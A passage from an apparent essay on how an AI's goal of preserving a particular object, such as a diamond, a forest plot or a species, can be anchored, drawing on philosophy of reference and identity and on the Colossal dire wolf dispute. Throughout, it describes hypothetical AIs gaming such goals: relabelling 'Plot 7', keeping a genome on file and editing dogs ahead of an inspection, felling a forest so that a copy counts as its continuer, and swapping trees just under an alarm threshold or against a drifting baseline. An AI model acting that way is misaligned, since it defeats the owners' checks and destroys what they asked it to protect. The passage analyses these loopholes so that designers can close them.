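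Repeated pointing reduces the description needed. Devitt allows for this with names, which people may ground in the same object many times. In the vault, the owner could record a camera image, a weight and a hardness test. The lamp affects the image but not the scales, so it is ruled out as the thing the owner means, and grinding down the back of the diamond would change the weight. Where several candidates remain, Arbital recommends that the AI ask its programmers which one they meant instead of pursuing a weighted mixture. But the AI must then be able to find its programmers in the new model too, which may raise the same problem.

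### How an anchor can drift

The philosopher Gareth Evans raised a different difficulty for Kripke in 1973. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and thought the name referred to an island. He intended to use the name as the sailors did, and his readers intended to use it as he did, so Kripke's chain seems to lead back to the mainland. Yet the name now refers to the island. The real history is more complicated, and Burgess's *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the 16th century, long after Polo.

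Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, answers on Kripke's behalf that people can baptise things without meaning to. Some events acquire properties from what happens later. A recording by Louis Armstrong became the first instance of scat only because other singers took up the style. Similarly, a mistaken use of a name can turn out to have been a baptism if people go on to use the name routinely for the new object. In Michaelson's simplified version of the story, the baptiser was probably Diogo Dias, a Portuguese captain who came across the island in about 1500 while carrying a map that showed a "Madagascar" in that area.

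This would be a bad rule for an anchor, though it may be right about language. Suppose a clerk mistypes the coordinates of "Plot 7", and for ten years rangers and software use the name for the wood next door. By Michaelson's standard, "Plot 7" may now mean that wood, and an AI told to protect Plot 7 would be free to cut down the original. The AI might even cause the change in meaning itself by editing a few labels. It is safer to anchor the name to the dated record and treat any later use that departs from it as a mistake to correct. Arbital's list of open research tasks includes a similar one, proving that an agent would treat the identity of the objects it values as a historical fact and not as something its own choices can affect. The owner should still be able to set a new anchor, but only through a deliberate decision.

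### Paintings, animals, species and ecosystems

Artifacts are usually the easiest things to identify. A painting has edges, an inventory number and often a photograph, and the main decision is whether to include things such as the frame or a later coat of varnish. Works that exist in several copies are harder to identify. Someone who asks an AI to preserve one of Grayson Perry's tapestries may mean a particular weaving or the design, and the AI can't tell which if the person only points at the cloth.

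An animal is nearly as easy, because it has a skin and moves about in one piece. Plants are harder. A stand of aspens can be a single organism with hundreds of trunks growing from shared roots, so a ranger who tags one trunk has to say whether the tag is for that trunk or the whole organism.

It is not obvious that a species is a particular thing. On the traditional view, a species is a class, and an organism belongs to it by having the right traits. In 1974 the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is instead an individual, meaning one thing with a location and a history. On his view, a wolf is part of its species much as a cell is part of the wolf, and *Canis lupus* is a proper name. The philosopher David Hull developed the idea and accepted that if animals exactly like an extinct species evolved again from different ancestors, they would be a new species. Some philosophers still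 think of species as kinds whose members share a cluster of properties.

If Ghiselin and Hull are right, an AI can have an anchor for a species just as it can for a diamond. Taxonomists already do something very like Kripke's baptism when they tie a new name to a type specimen, a preserved organism that need not be typical. They state in their published account that the name is for a species, which supplies the general term that Devitt and Sterelny said a namer needs. If the species is the wolf, a goal with this anchor protects the lineage rather than any one wolf, so every wolf alive today can die without the goal failing, as long as their descendants live on.

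Ecosystems are the hardest of the four because few have a clear edge. A surveyor can run a tape around the plot of 1,000 trees, but fungi grow under it, deer walk across it, and the stream flows in from outside. Ecologists often choose a boundary to suit the question they are asking. Someone studying water might take the whole valley that drains into the stream, and someone studying wolves would need a far larger area. Pointing at the forest can't reveal a true edge if it has none, so a person has to decide where the edge is and which residents count.

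Map coordinates identify a place, so if the AI kept using them to judge success, a plantation on the same ground would count as the protected forest. The AI can use coordinates to identify the trees, soil and fungi present on the anchor date, but after that it has to track the living things, using whatever rule connects a forest to its later stages.

### Colossal's dire wolves

The choice between traits and descent became a public dispute in April 2025, when Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which had died out in the Americas about 12,000 years earlier. Colossal had produced three pups by editing the DNA of gray wolves. Boing Boing's *Colossal exaggeration* (2025) quotes the company's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, as calling them "grey wolves with 20 edits". Shapiro has still defended the name, using a morphological concept of species,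 which classifies animals by how they look. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* objects that most scientists define a species as a group of organisms that can breed together and have fertile offspring.

The pups are not dire wolves by descent. Dire wolves and gray wolves had been separate for millions of years, though estimates of when they diverged differ. Live Science's *Colossal's de-extincted 'dire wolf' isn't a dire wolf* puts the split between dire wolves and the ancestors of gray wolves at roughly six million years ago. Colossal's own preprint, as National Geographic reports, dates the dire wolf lineage to about 4.5 million years ago, when two earlier kinds of canid interbred. Shapiro's team found that dire wolves and gray wolves share 99.5% of their DNA, according to Scientific American. Colossal made 20 edits, while the remaining 0.5% comes to some 12 million differences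 in a genome of about 2.4 billion letters.

The wild-dog experts of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, responded on 18 April with *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025). The statement concludes that the three animals are neither dire wolves nor acceptable proxies, meaning stand-ins for an extinct species. Neither of its two reasons relies on ancestry. It says there is no evidence that the pups' observable traits differ from those of gray wolves and resemble those of dire wolves, and that what anyone can know about an extinct animal's traits and behaviour is limited. The specialists thus thought that Colossal had failed even by a standard based on traits.

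The two sides also disagree about the IUCN's guidelines on proxies. Colossal says its project "fully aligns" with them, and Colossal's *IUCN SSC Alignment* describes the benefit as techniques that could help endangered canids, not the release of the pups. The Canid Specialist Group agrees that gene editing might one day help small, inbred populations. But it says the pups contribute nothing to conservation, and that the dire wolf's prey and ecological niche no longer exist. Phil Seddon, who chaired the working group that drew up the guidelines, told Science Media Centre NZ that the animals were "GMO wolves".

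The pups may fail both the trait standard and the ancestry standard, but a better copy would force a choice between the two. If Colossal made all 12 million edits and the animals grew up exactly like dire wolves, they would count as dire wolves under Shapiro's concept but would still belong to the wrong lineage under a strict reading of Hull. The same choice arises for living species. An AI with a trait-based goal of preserving the gray wolf could let every wolf die, keep the genome on file, and edit some dogs to have wolf traits when an inspection was due.

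Descent is not the only causal link, however. Shapiro's team took DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, and the company used what it learned from ancient DNA to choose its edits. Two dire wolves are therefore among the causes of the pups, roughly as an original is among the causes of a copy rebuilt from a scan of it. If any causal link could satisfy a history condition, this one would.

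## What must connect the original to the later thing

If Colossal's pups satisfied a history condition for dire wolves, the condition would be little use to anyone trying to keep a lineage alive. A designer therefore has to specify which ways of getting from one stage to the next are allowed. Philosophers have proposed several relations that might connect the earlier and later stages of one thing, mostly to explain how a person or a table lasts through time.

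Four possible futures for the plot of 1,000 trees can serve as tests:

- The undisturbed forest. Nobody touches the plot for fifty years.
- The regrown forest. Fire kills every tree, and new ones come up from seed that the old ones dropped.
- The rebuilt forest. An AI scans the plot in complete detail, clears it, and makes an exact copy from the scan out of new material.
- The plantation. An AI clears the plot and plants another wood, using a catalogue of typical woodland.

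The undisturbed forest should meet the history condition, and the plantation and the rebuilt forest should not. The rebuilt forest is a scan-and-rebuild copy, which the condition is meant to exclude. The regrown forest is disputable because Elliot thought that even unaided regrowth after mining fell a little short of the original. This section first treats only the trees as part of the forest, and later considers the problems that arise when the soil is included.

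### An unbroken path

Hawley, in *Sticking Stages Together*, imagines dipping a green tennis ball in purple paint. Tomorrow, many other balls will look more like today's green ball than the purple one will. The purple ball seems to differ from the others in that one could trace an unbroken, ball-filled path through space and time from today's ball to it.

This test works well enough for a diamond on a pedestal, but badly for a forest. An AI could replace the trees one a night, with scanned copies or with catalogue stock, and the forest would still pass the test because a forest would stand on the plot at every moment. Hawley's own counterexample is a cauldron of porridge, in which one can trace a continuous porridge-filled region from one side to the other without following any single blob. The regrown forest fails the test because for a while after the fire the plot holds only seeds.

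A more detailed record of the path would not solve the problem. In the 1970s Kripke and the philosopher David Armstrong lectured on a thought experiment about a perfectly uniform disc made of continuous matter, with no atoms. A record of the disc's complete state at every moment would be the same whether the disc was spinning or still. Yet the piece now nearest the door will soon be on the far side if the disc is spinning, and will stay where it is if the disc is still. So even a complete set of snapshots doesn't determine which later piece continues which earlier one.

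One could reply that there is no fact about whether such a disc spins. Hawley finds this coherent but odd, because there would then be no fact about what would have happened if someone had splashed paint on the disc. Hawley concludes that the stages of a single object stand in some further relation that their own properties and positions do not determine. Real diamonds have flaws that a camera could follow, but a system that can make good replicas can copy the flaws too.

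Armstrong thought the further relation was causal. He called the unbroken path "an observable sign of" a causal relation between a thing's phases, in a passage quoted in Zimmerman's *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival* (1999).

### Dependence and marks

One simple causal test is whether the later thing would have been different if the earlier one had been different. David Lewis based his analysis of causation on this kind of counterfactual dependence. The test excludes the plantation, which would have been the same whatever had grown on the plot before, but the regrown forest passes because different parent trees would have dropped different seed.

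Unfortunately, the rebuilt forest also passes. If an oak had stood a metre further left before the scan, its copy would stand a metre further left too. In the undisturbed forest, fifty years of storms and beetles may erase most effects of where that oak stood. A measure based on how strongly the later forest depends on the original would then score the copy higher than the undisturbed forest.

Dependence can also be missing when nobody has replaced anything. Suppose the diamond vault contains a machine that will drop an identical replica onto the pedestal if the diamond disappears. The diamond stays where it is and the machine never runs. Yet a diamond like it would have been on the pedestal at one minute past noon whether or not the original had been there at noon. Lewis's approach lets us trace the dependence through many short steps, which helps if the machine is slow but not if it is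 fast enough.

Wesley Salmon instead distinguished real causal processes from pseudo-processes by their ability to transmit a signal or carry a mark, as Zimmerman summarises his view. The spot of light that a rotating lamp throws on a wall is a pseudo-process. If someone holds red glass against the wall, the spot turns red as it crosses the glass and then turns white again. A notch cut in an oak remains as a scar. Seedlings don't inherit notches but can inherit mutations, so whether this test connects the regrown forest to the original depends on which kind of mark is used.

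A good scan would record the notch, and the copy would have one too. Copying through data files, cables and building machines is a real causal process, and it carries marks very well. Marks have some use as evidence, because a ranger who secretly cut a notch after the scan might find it missing from the copy. But an AI could record the new notch by scanning the plot again minutes before felling it.

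### Things that produce their own later stages

In 1922 the psychologist Kurt Lewin coined the term genidentity for the relation between two objects when one has developed from the other. The objects need not be alike. They are partly genidentical if some part of the later one was present in the earlier one. They are totally genidentical if no other object at either time is partly genidentical with one of them, which roughly means that nothing has been added or lost. If two objects are totally genidentical, then at every moment between them there is an object totally genidentical with both.

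A diamond in a vault comes close to total genidentity, but a forest never does, because leaves blow away and deer eat the acorns. Partial genidentity is more promising because it excludes a forest rebuilt entirely from new material. But an AI could easily satisfy it by pulping the felled trees and making the copy from the pulp. Sharing matter is also a poor test because old forests replace most of their matter over time.

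Immanent causation concerns what does the producing. A thing persists, on this view, only if its own earlier state helps to bring about its later one. *Persistence and Divine Conservation* gives the reason: if an object's existence were no part of the cause of a very similar object a moment later, the result would be "replacement by a duplicate". Zimmerman states the principle more exactly. A thing's stage at an instant is the event of its having all the intrinsic properties it has then. If the thing persists throughout a stretch of time, then for every instant *t* in that stretch there is an interval leading up to *t* such that

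the thing's stages during the interval, taken together, are a partial cause of its stage at *t*.

Zimmerman uses an interval because time is continuous, so no single moment comes just before *t*. The cause is only partial because sun and rain also help produce tomorrow's forest.

This principle covers only periods in which the thing exists, not gaps. Zimmerman therefore adds a rule for a thing that stops existing and later returns. Its last stage before the gap must be a partial cause of its first stage afterwards, and no set of conditions at any time during the gap may be sufficient by itself for the return. The rebuilt forest fails the second requirement because, once the AI has cleared the plot, the scan and the building machinery are sufficient to produce it.

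Zimmerman's paper asks whether a materialist can believe in the resurrection of the dead, and responds to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Van Inwagen holds that if fire destroyed a manuscript handwritten by Augustine, even God could not bring back the original by making a perfect copy. God's knowledge of the old manuscript would be a cause of the new one, but the causal chain would run through God's mind and not through the manuscript.

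The rule for gaps is very strict, since things that come back in ordinary life do so because of something that existed in the meantime. After the fire, the seeds and the ground are enough to produce the regrown forest, so under this rule the forest cannot return if it ceased to exist when the trees burned. If the seeds are a dormant stage of the forest, there was no gap and the rule doesn't apply. The rule cannot determine which description is right.

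Van Inwagen's account of living things suggests that seeds do not preserve an individual tree. A person's child, or even a clone, does not continue the parent's life, so an oak seedling is a new oak. A forest could still outlive its trees if it is the kind of thing that lasts through generations. *The Construction of Biological ‘Inter-Identity’ as the Outcome of a Complex Process* similarly argues that biological identity extends beyond any one individual, because every cell comes from an earlier cell. But descent understood this broadly also connects the plantation to the forest, since nursery birches and wild birches have common ancestors.

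Montévil and Mossio (2020), in *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice*, describe two ways in which biologists identify organisms: historically, by genealogy, and relationally, by the distinctive relations among an organism's parts and between the organism and its surroundings. They argue that each way needs the other. If the same holds for forests, neither seedlings of the right parentage nor the right web of roots, fungi and shade is enough on its own. A patchy fire that left part of that web working would then damage the forest's continuity less than one that sterilised the ground.

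With only the trees counted, the tests come out as follows.

| Relation | Undisturbed | Regrown | Rebuilt | Plantation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken path | Passes | Fails while only seeds remain | Passes if the AI swaps trees gradually | Passes if the AI swaps trees gradually |
| Counterfactual dependence | Passes, unless a replica is on standby | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Transmission of marks | Passes | Passes for inherited marks | Passes for marks in the scan | Fails |
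| Partial genidentity | Passes | Passes | Fails if the material is new | Fails if the material is new |
| Immanent causation | Passes | Passes if seeds are a stage of the forest | Fails if the AI clears the plot first | Fails if the AI clears the plot first |

### No passage through a stored description alone

Causal descent alone cannot exclude a scan-and-rebuild copy, because the copy does descend from the original. The forest reflects light into a scanner, the scanner writes a file, and the file guides a machine that builds the copy. A designer who wants to exclude the copy has to object to the way it descends from the original, and the obvious objection is that at one point only a description of the forest remained.

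The history condition must therefore also exclude continuity that passes through a stored description alone. At every moment between the original and the later thing, some part or stage of the original must still exist, and the later thing must come from it.

A frozen embryo meets this requirement because its cells are still there, and after thawing it grows by its own processes, without anyone consulting a record of its earlier state. A file containing the embryo's genome would not meet it, even if a laboratory could use the file to make the DNA and grow an animal.

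A seed differs from a scan of the forest in its past as well as in how it works. A critic might call the difference in how they work superficial, with some reason, because DNA is itself a stored description, which a seed packs with some machinery. A seed does much of its own building, whereas a file needs an outside reader and builder, but an engineer might one day put a scan inside a device that grew into a forest. The device would still have a different past, because somebody made it to imitate a seed, whereas a real seed developed as part of a tree that belonged to the forest on the anchor date.

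Seed banks are a mixed case. The jars hold living descendants of the trees, but nothing in them records where each tree stood or which fungi grew on its roots. Anyone replanting the forest in its old pattern would also need a map, so the new forest would get its lineages from the seeds and its layout from a description.

When a crew takes down an old barn, stores the numbered beams and rebuilds it from a drawing, the beams survive, but for a time their arrangement exists only on paper. Van Inwagen denies that God could bring back a cremated man by reassembling his atoms, because a miracle, and not the man's own life, would have put them in place. That argument has less force against the barn, because builders also put its beams in place the first time.

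The word "alone" allows the seed bank and the barn, but it also creates a loophole. An AI could keep one original oak and rebuild the other 999 trees from the scan, and the forest would not have passed through a description alone. To close the loophole, the owner has to specify which features matter and how each may be passed on. For example, the owner might require the trees to be passed on through living tissue but allow their positions to be recorded on a map.

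Even that leaves awkward cases. Suppose an AI takes a cutting from each of the 1,000 trees, fells the forest, and plants the rooted cuttings at the recorded coordinates. Every new tree has grown from the tissue of an old one, and only the layout was reproduced from a file. An owner who still feels cheated presumably also wanted something else, such as old trunks with holes for owls, and needs to add it to the list.

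### Normal causes and reliable ones

Derek Parfit asked a similar question about people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If a person's survival depends on their memories and character continuing, what must cause them to continue? He distinguished three answers: the normal cause, any reliable cause, or any cause at all. He thought that any cause would be enough to preserve what matters in survival. He compared this to artificial eyes. If they gave people the same visual experiences as natural eyes, few would mind that the cause was abnormal.

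If only normal causes count, the undisturbed forest passes, and so does the regrown one if fire and reseeding are part of how such forests live. If any reliable cause counts, the rebuilt forest also passes, as long as the scanner and the building machine are reliable. If any cause counts, the rebuilt forest passes even if the scanner works only once in a hundred attempts. The plantation fails in all three cases because the original forest did not cause any resemblance it has.

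A history condition has to stay close to the normal cause of survival while allowing some exceptions. Trees don't normally survive by being dug up to save them from a flood, and embryos don't normally survive by being frozen. Zimmerman makes a similar point about the body, noting that a pacemaker can take over control of a person's heartbeat without ending that person's life. So a designer would probably start with the normal causes and add a list of permitted rescues, such as transplanting, grafting and cold storage. The list would reflect what owners and experts accept, and I doubt any general theory of causation would produce it.

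Parfit would ask why it should matter how a result came about if the result is equally good. For people, his answer that it shouldn't matter depended on a further claim, that identity is not what matters in survival. An owner who asks for the protection of *this* forest already holds that the forest's identity matters.

### When there are two continuers

Some things can divide without being copied. A landslide may cut an aspen's root system in half, leaving two living stands where there was one. Each half grew out of the original without a break.

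Zimmerman discusses an imaginary creature with two brains and two sets of organs, either of which can run its body alone. If an accident destroyed the left half, the creature would plausibly survive as the right half. If a surgeon separated the halves and both lived, they could not both be the original, because they would be two creatures, and neither would have the better claim. Whether the right half is the original therefore depends partly on what happened to the left half. This violates the "only x and y" principle, according to which events elsewhere cannot affect whether a single thing lasted along a given path. Zimmerman argues that materialists like van Inwagen have to give up the principle. Those who think that objects have temporal parts can avoid the problem by holding that there were two creatures all along, which shared their earlier stages as two roads can share a stretch.

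In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick accepted that whether a later thing is the original can depend on its rivals, and he built a theory on this. On his view, a later thing is the original if it is the original's closest continuer, meaning that it grew out of the original, is close enough to it, and has no rival that is equally close or closer. His example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who scattered when the Nazis came to power. Suppose three members went on meeting in Istanbul. Their group would be the Vienna Circle if all the other members were dead, but not if nine others had been meeting in America.

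Nozick's closest continuer theory could give an AI an incentive to destroy the forest it is meant to preserve. While the forest stands, it continues its earlier self more closely than any copy could. Once the AI has felled it, a copy may be the closest continuer left and so count as the forest. Nozick also requires a continuer to be close enough, but that removes the incentive only if no scan-and-rebuild copy can meet the requirement. A safer rule would first exclude anything that arose by an unapproved route and then compare whatever remains.

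Ties cause a different problem. If the two aspen stands are equally close to the original, Nozick's theory implies that neither is the original, so a measure based on it would show a total loss even though every trunk was alive. Hardly any owner would want that. Zimmerman's rule is to choose the earlier of two continuers that appear at different times, which doesn't help here because both stands have been there since the landslide. A preservation measure can count both stands, since it doesn't require picking one as the original. Paintings and diamonds rarely divide this way, but cuttings, seed collections and wolf packs do.

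### Two formal accounts from 2026

Two papers about AI systems turn some of these ideas into definitions. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) asks which physical process in an AI system, if any, could be a candidate for consciousness, and so must define when a process remains the same one through restarts and changes of hardware. The theory's account of continuity doesn't mention consciousness, so it can also be applied to a forest.

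Let *B* be the region of the world under study, here the forest. A constitutive causal bridge connects *B* at one time to *B* at the next if four conditions hold:

1. *B* has causally relevant variables at both times.
2. Changing the earlier variables, with outside conditions fixed, would change the probabilities of the later ones.
3. At least one causal path between them runs through physical things inside *B*.
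4. There is no moment at which every such path has ended and the later *B* comes solely from things outside it.

A constitutive causal lineage is a series of stages with a bridge between each stage and the next:

*B*(t₀) → *B*(t₁) → … → *B*(tₙ)

A reconstruction event happens when no bridge crosses some moment and a later thing, started from information kept outside the broken chain, takes over the original's role. Having a backup does not by itself break a lineage. Dormancy need not break it either, so a frozen embryo can keep its lineage.

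A forest rebuilt on bare rock fails the fourth condition. But an AI that clears a plot will usually leave the soil, and if the soil belongs to *B* and its nutrients are among the relevant variables, a causal path runs through *B* the whole time. The rebuilt forest and the plantation then both count as continuous with the original. This is the same loophole as with the one surviving oak. A designer could close it by requiring a separate bridge for the trees, but the definition does not include that requirement.

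Khadangi accepts that the results depend on the choice of regions, variables and level of detail. The paper asks researchers to declare these choices in advance and check whether reasonable alternatives give the same answer. Its experiments show that such choices can matter. In three language models, Khadangi searched for the smallest groups of layers that carried the effect of a choice between two words. The search succeeded for every prompt, but the groups changed when Khadangi divided the layers differently. Their average overlap was between 0.64 and 0.71, on a scale where 1 means identical.

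In another experiment, Khadangi saved a language model's working state, shut down the process, and started a new one from the saved state. In all 12 trials the new process reproduced the reference computation exactly. The trials show that a system can be restarted this way without changing what it does. They can't show that the restart breaks the lineage, because Khadangi's protocol assumes that it does. A laptop does much the same thing when it copies its memory to disk before hibernating, and most people would say that it had been suspended. Whether the restart counts as a break or a suspension depends on whether the disk is inside *B*.

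Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, proposes no test of continuity at all and asks what follows whichever test one adopts. In this framework, a history is a network of states and of modifications that lead from one state to another. Each state *x* has a set *C*(*x*) of things that could count as continuations. Each modification *f* from *x* to *y* has a relation *R*_f, which specifies which members of *C*(*y*) can descend from which members of *C*(*x*). Starting from an original γ, one finds its descendants step by step:

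*L*₀ = {γ}, and *L*ᵢ = everything that the relation for step *i* connects to some member of *L*ᵢ₋₁

The original is preserved if every set in this series has exactly one member. It is diluted if no set is empty but at least one has several members, and dead if any set is empty. Death is permanent because an empty set has no descendants. The forest is preserved if it stands undisturbed, diluted if a ranger sends its seed to two vaults before a fire, and dead if the fire leaves no seed.

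Shkrob separates possible descent from recognition, the decision about which descendants count as the original's successors. The main result about recognition is that any rule using only the represented structure must treat two descendants alike if some symmetry of the representation swaps them while leaving the starting point and the range of decisions unchanged. The rule can accept both, reject both or leave both undecided.

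Shkrob gives an example from algebra. The polynomial *x*² + 1 does not factor over the real numbers, but over the complex numbers it splits into *x* − *i* and *x* + *i*. Complex conjugation swaps the two factors and leaves every real number unchanged, so nothing in the structure singles out either factor as the successor. If the representation cannot distinguish the seed lots in the two vaults, an owner who wants exactly one official successor has to add detail to the representation, use an outside rule such as a deed that names one vault, or consider only one vault from the start.

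Realization is a separate matter, since a possible descendant may never come to exist. To address this, Shkrob defines a cut number, the smallest number of intermediate or final descendants whose absence would leave the original with no surviving line. The cut number is 1 if all the seed travels to the two vaults in a single batch, because losing that batch ends the line, and 2 if the seed travels in two separate batches. The forest is diluted either way, but the second plan is safer, and a preservation measure could reward it.

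The framework treats each continuation independently, so any descendant of two continuations together must also be a descendant of at least one of them alone. This is a limitation for living things. A forest that regrows only if both its seeds and its soil fungi survive doesn't fit, unless the modeller adds an entry for seeds and fungi together. Shkrob also leaves the sets and relations entirely to the user, so if a designer enters the scan-and-rebuild copy as a descendant of the forest, the framework counts the forest as preserved. Khadangi's bridges could supply some of the missing relations, but someone must first decide whether the soil's survival is enough for the forest to count as surviving.

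## Gradual replacement and the ship of Theseus

Forests lose old trees and grow new ones, and maintaining a ship involves replacing its planks. A history condition therefore has to permit some replacement, but a patient AI could use that permission to get rid of the original a little at a time.

The oldest version of the problem comes from Plutarch, a Greek biographer of about 100 AD. He reports that until about 300 BC the Athenians kept the ship in which the hero Theseus had sailed home from Crete, replacing its planks as they decayed. Philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship.

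The argument is hard to settle because change is puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) introduces the puzzle with two statements that both seem true. If a thing really changes, there cannot be one and the same thing before and after the change. But if there is not one and the same thing before and after, nothing has changed. Aristotle answered by separating accidental changes, such as painting a house, from essential ones, which end the thing's existence. Replacing one plank looks like an accidental change, but replacing every plank may not be, even though it consists only of single replacements.

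In 1655 Thomas Hobbes added a second ship to the puzzle. Suppose a man collected the old planks as the Athenians discarded them, then reassembled them in the same order. His ship would have all the original wood, while the repaired ship would have the continuous history. If both were the ship of Theseus, two ships would be numerically one, which Hobbes called absurd. He thought the answer depended on what the word "ship" names. If it names a quantity of matter in a certain shape, a half-replaced ship is partly the same ship and partly not.

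An AI could do the same thing to the forest plot. Each year it would dig up a few of the 1,000 trees, replant them in the same layout on another site, and fill the holes with trees from a distant nursery. Eventually there would be two plots, one with the original trees and one on the original ground.

### How small changes add up

Suppose the plot's owner installs an alarm that sounds if 2% of the trees, 20 in all, are new in any one year. If the AI swaps ten original trees a year for imported ones and no other trees die, the alarm never sounds, and after 100 years no original tree is left. An AI that swapped 19 a year would also avoid the alarm and would finish in 53 years.

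If the AI picks 1% of all the trees at random each year, it will sometimes remove trees that it brought in earlier, so the originals disappear more slowly. The expected number left after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = 1,000 × 0.99^*t*

Half the originals remain after about 69 years and a tenth after about 230.

| Years | Originals left if the AI swaps only originals | Originals left if it picks at random |
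|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 900 | 904 |
| 50 | 500 | 605 |
| 69 | 310 | 500 |
| 100 | 0 | 366 |
| 230 | 0 | 99 |

The alarm fails because it treats "close enough to last year" as "the same as last year". Numerical identity is transitive, so if *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. De Freitas and Rips (2024) point out in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* that similarity need not work this way. One thing can be similar to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being similar to the third.

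The same point can be put as an inequality. Let *d*(*a*, *b*) be the share of places in the plot where forest *a* and forest *b* have different trees, and let *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the forest in successive years. If the share is at most 0.02 from each year to the next, all that follows about the whole period is

*d*(*s*₀, *s*ₙ) ≤ 0.02 × *n*

After 50 years the right-hand side reaches 1, and the alarm's silence is compatible with the loss of every original tree.

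### Why a ban on replacement fails

The simplest defence would be to forbid replacement. A few philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm, have held that strictly speaking nothing survives the loss of a part. A ban on replacement could work for the diamond, which doesn't need new carbon atoms, but not for an animal, which has to replace its matter to stay alive.

Sender and Milo (2021), in *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, estimate that the body replaces about 80 grams of cells a day, give or take 20. By number, most of these are blood cells. The Weizmann Institute's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* puts the daily total at around 330 billion, enough to match the body's total cell count in roughly 80 days. Fischetti, writing in Scientific American, gives the rate as about 1% of all cells a day. At that rate, the body would reach a limit of 2% replacement a year on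 the second day.

The body replaces its short-lived cells repeatedly while others last for decades, so people are not made of entirely new cells every 80 days. According to Fischetti, cells in the lining of the gut typically last less than a week and blood cells between three and 120 days, but fat cells last 12 years on average and muscle cells 50. Sender and Milo found that blood cells account for about 80% of the cells replaced but only about 40% of the mass replaced, because they are light.

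Setting a limit for a protected animal would therefore require a separate figure for each tissue, and the published figures do not always agree. *Incomplete Healing as a Cause of Aging* gives yearly turnover of 10% for fat and 6.6% for skeletal muscle. The fat figure is roughly in line with Fischetti's 12 years, but the muscle figure implies that muscle cells last about 15 years, less than a third of Fischetti's figure.

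Trees last longer than most cells, but they die too. Ecologists who track tagged trees in long-term plots commonly find that about 1 or 2% die each year in mature forest, and a drought or storm can make a single year far worse. At 1%, the untouched plot loses ten trees a year, as many as the AI was swapping. An AI that had to prevent all of those deaths would be propping and spraying old trees indefinitely, and young trees wouldn't get enough light to replace them.

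Four weaker rules permit some turnover and try to limit the abuse of it.

### A cap on the rate

The 2% alarm caps the rate of replacement. The owner can lower the cap only so far, because natural deaths vary from year to year and the cap has to stay well above their average rate. If each tree has a 1% chance of dying in a given year, independently of the others, the plot will lose 15 or more trees about one year in twelve, and 20 or more about one year in 300. An alarm set at 15 would give enough false alarms that people would soon ignore it. Real deaths also come in clusters, since one storm can bring down many trees, so the owner might need a threshold well above 20.

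The AI can use whatever margin the owner leaves. It could wait until December, count the trees that had died naturally, and swap enough others to bring the total to 19. In an average year, ten trees die naturally, so it could swap about nine. If the alarm counted by calendar year, the AI could also swap 19 trees in the last week of December and another 19 in the first week of January. A rolling twelve-month window would prevent the second trick but not the first.

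A cap does not limit the total, but it is still useful against an AI that is trying to act quickly. It gives people time to notice what is happening, which helps a good deal if someone is looking for the right thing.

### A quota of original parts

The owner could limit the total replaced by requiring that some fixed share of the original always remain. This follows Hobbes's idea that a ship can be partly the same. The Antique and Classic Boat Society, an American club, similarly counts a boat as preserved if at least 60% of its original deck and topsides material survives.

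The USS *Constitution*, a frigate launched in 1797, would fail that test, since as little as 8% of the ship may be original. Navy Secretary Charles Bonaparte wrote in a 1905 report that it was no longer the vessel that had captured the British frigate *Guerriere*. But the boat society itself says of the *Constitution* that "no one would consider it a replica". Japan's Ise Grand Shrine is a more extreme case. Its keepers rebuild it in new wood every twenty years, yet many people regard it as centuries old.

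A quota has the same problem when applied to the forest. At a natural death rate of 1% a year, the untouched plot falls below 60% original trees after about 51 years, breaching the quota even though nobody has done anything wrong. A lower quota only delays the breach. The quota also allows the AI to fell 400 trees on the first day, which may be far worse for owls and soil than losing the same number gradually over half a century.

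The AI also benefits from choosing which 60% to keep. It can keep 600 saplings and sell the big oaks if the quota counts trees, or keep the big oaks and clear everything else if the quota is measured by weight. If the rule requires only that the original material still exist, the AI could satisfy it with a stack of logs, just as Hobbes's collector had all the original planks before he assembled them.

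A quota suits things that hardly change on their own. A museum could reasonably insist that 95% of a painting's original paint stay on the canvas. Even then, the museum would need to specify which parts matter, because a face may take up less than 5% of the surface.

### Comparing with the first state

The 2% alarm compares each year's forest with the previous year's. A designer could instead compare every later forest with the forest on the anchor date, so that small differences add up in the score instead of resetting each January.

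Ecologists use the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for what happens when people take the most recent state as their standard. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described it in 1995. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation began, and that generation took the smaller stocks as normal. Most of the loss could therefore go unnoticed without anyone being dishonest.

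The forest plot would be vulnerable in the same way if a new ranger took over every 25 years. With ten swaps a year, each ranger loses 250 of the 1,000 original trees. The fourth ranger starts with 250 originals and ends with none, but may sincerely report that the plot looks much as it always has.

Software that updates what it treats as normal can have the same weakness. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that learned the usual patterns of traffic on a network and flagged departures from them as possible attacks. Because the detector learned from recent traffic, an attacker could contaminate its training data. In tests, the detector missed about 4% of attacks after training on clean data. When the attacker gradually increased the contamination over a few weeks, the chance of getting past the detector rose to about one half. *Antidote* also presents a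 defence against this contamination.

Later detectors seem to be harder to fool in this way. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems that keep training while in use were more robust to such poisoning. The forest's owner has an additional problem. A network attacker corrupts a detector's model of normal traffic, but an AI that swaps trees changes the forest itself, so even perfectly accurate measurements of last year's forest describe something the AI has already altered.

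A fixed baseline removes this weakness but brings back the difficulty of ordinary change. A network whose definition of normal never changed would raise an alarm whenever its users took up a new service. Likewise, a measure that compares species counts with the first survey wrongly penalizes the untouched forest as oaks replace its birches, and fails to penalize the AI's version if the imported trees match the survey.

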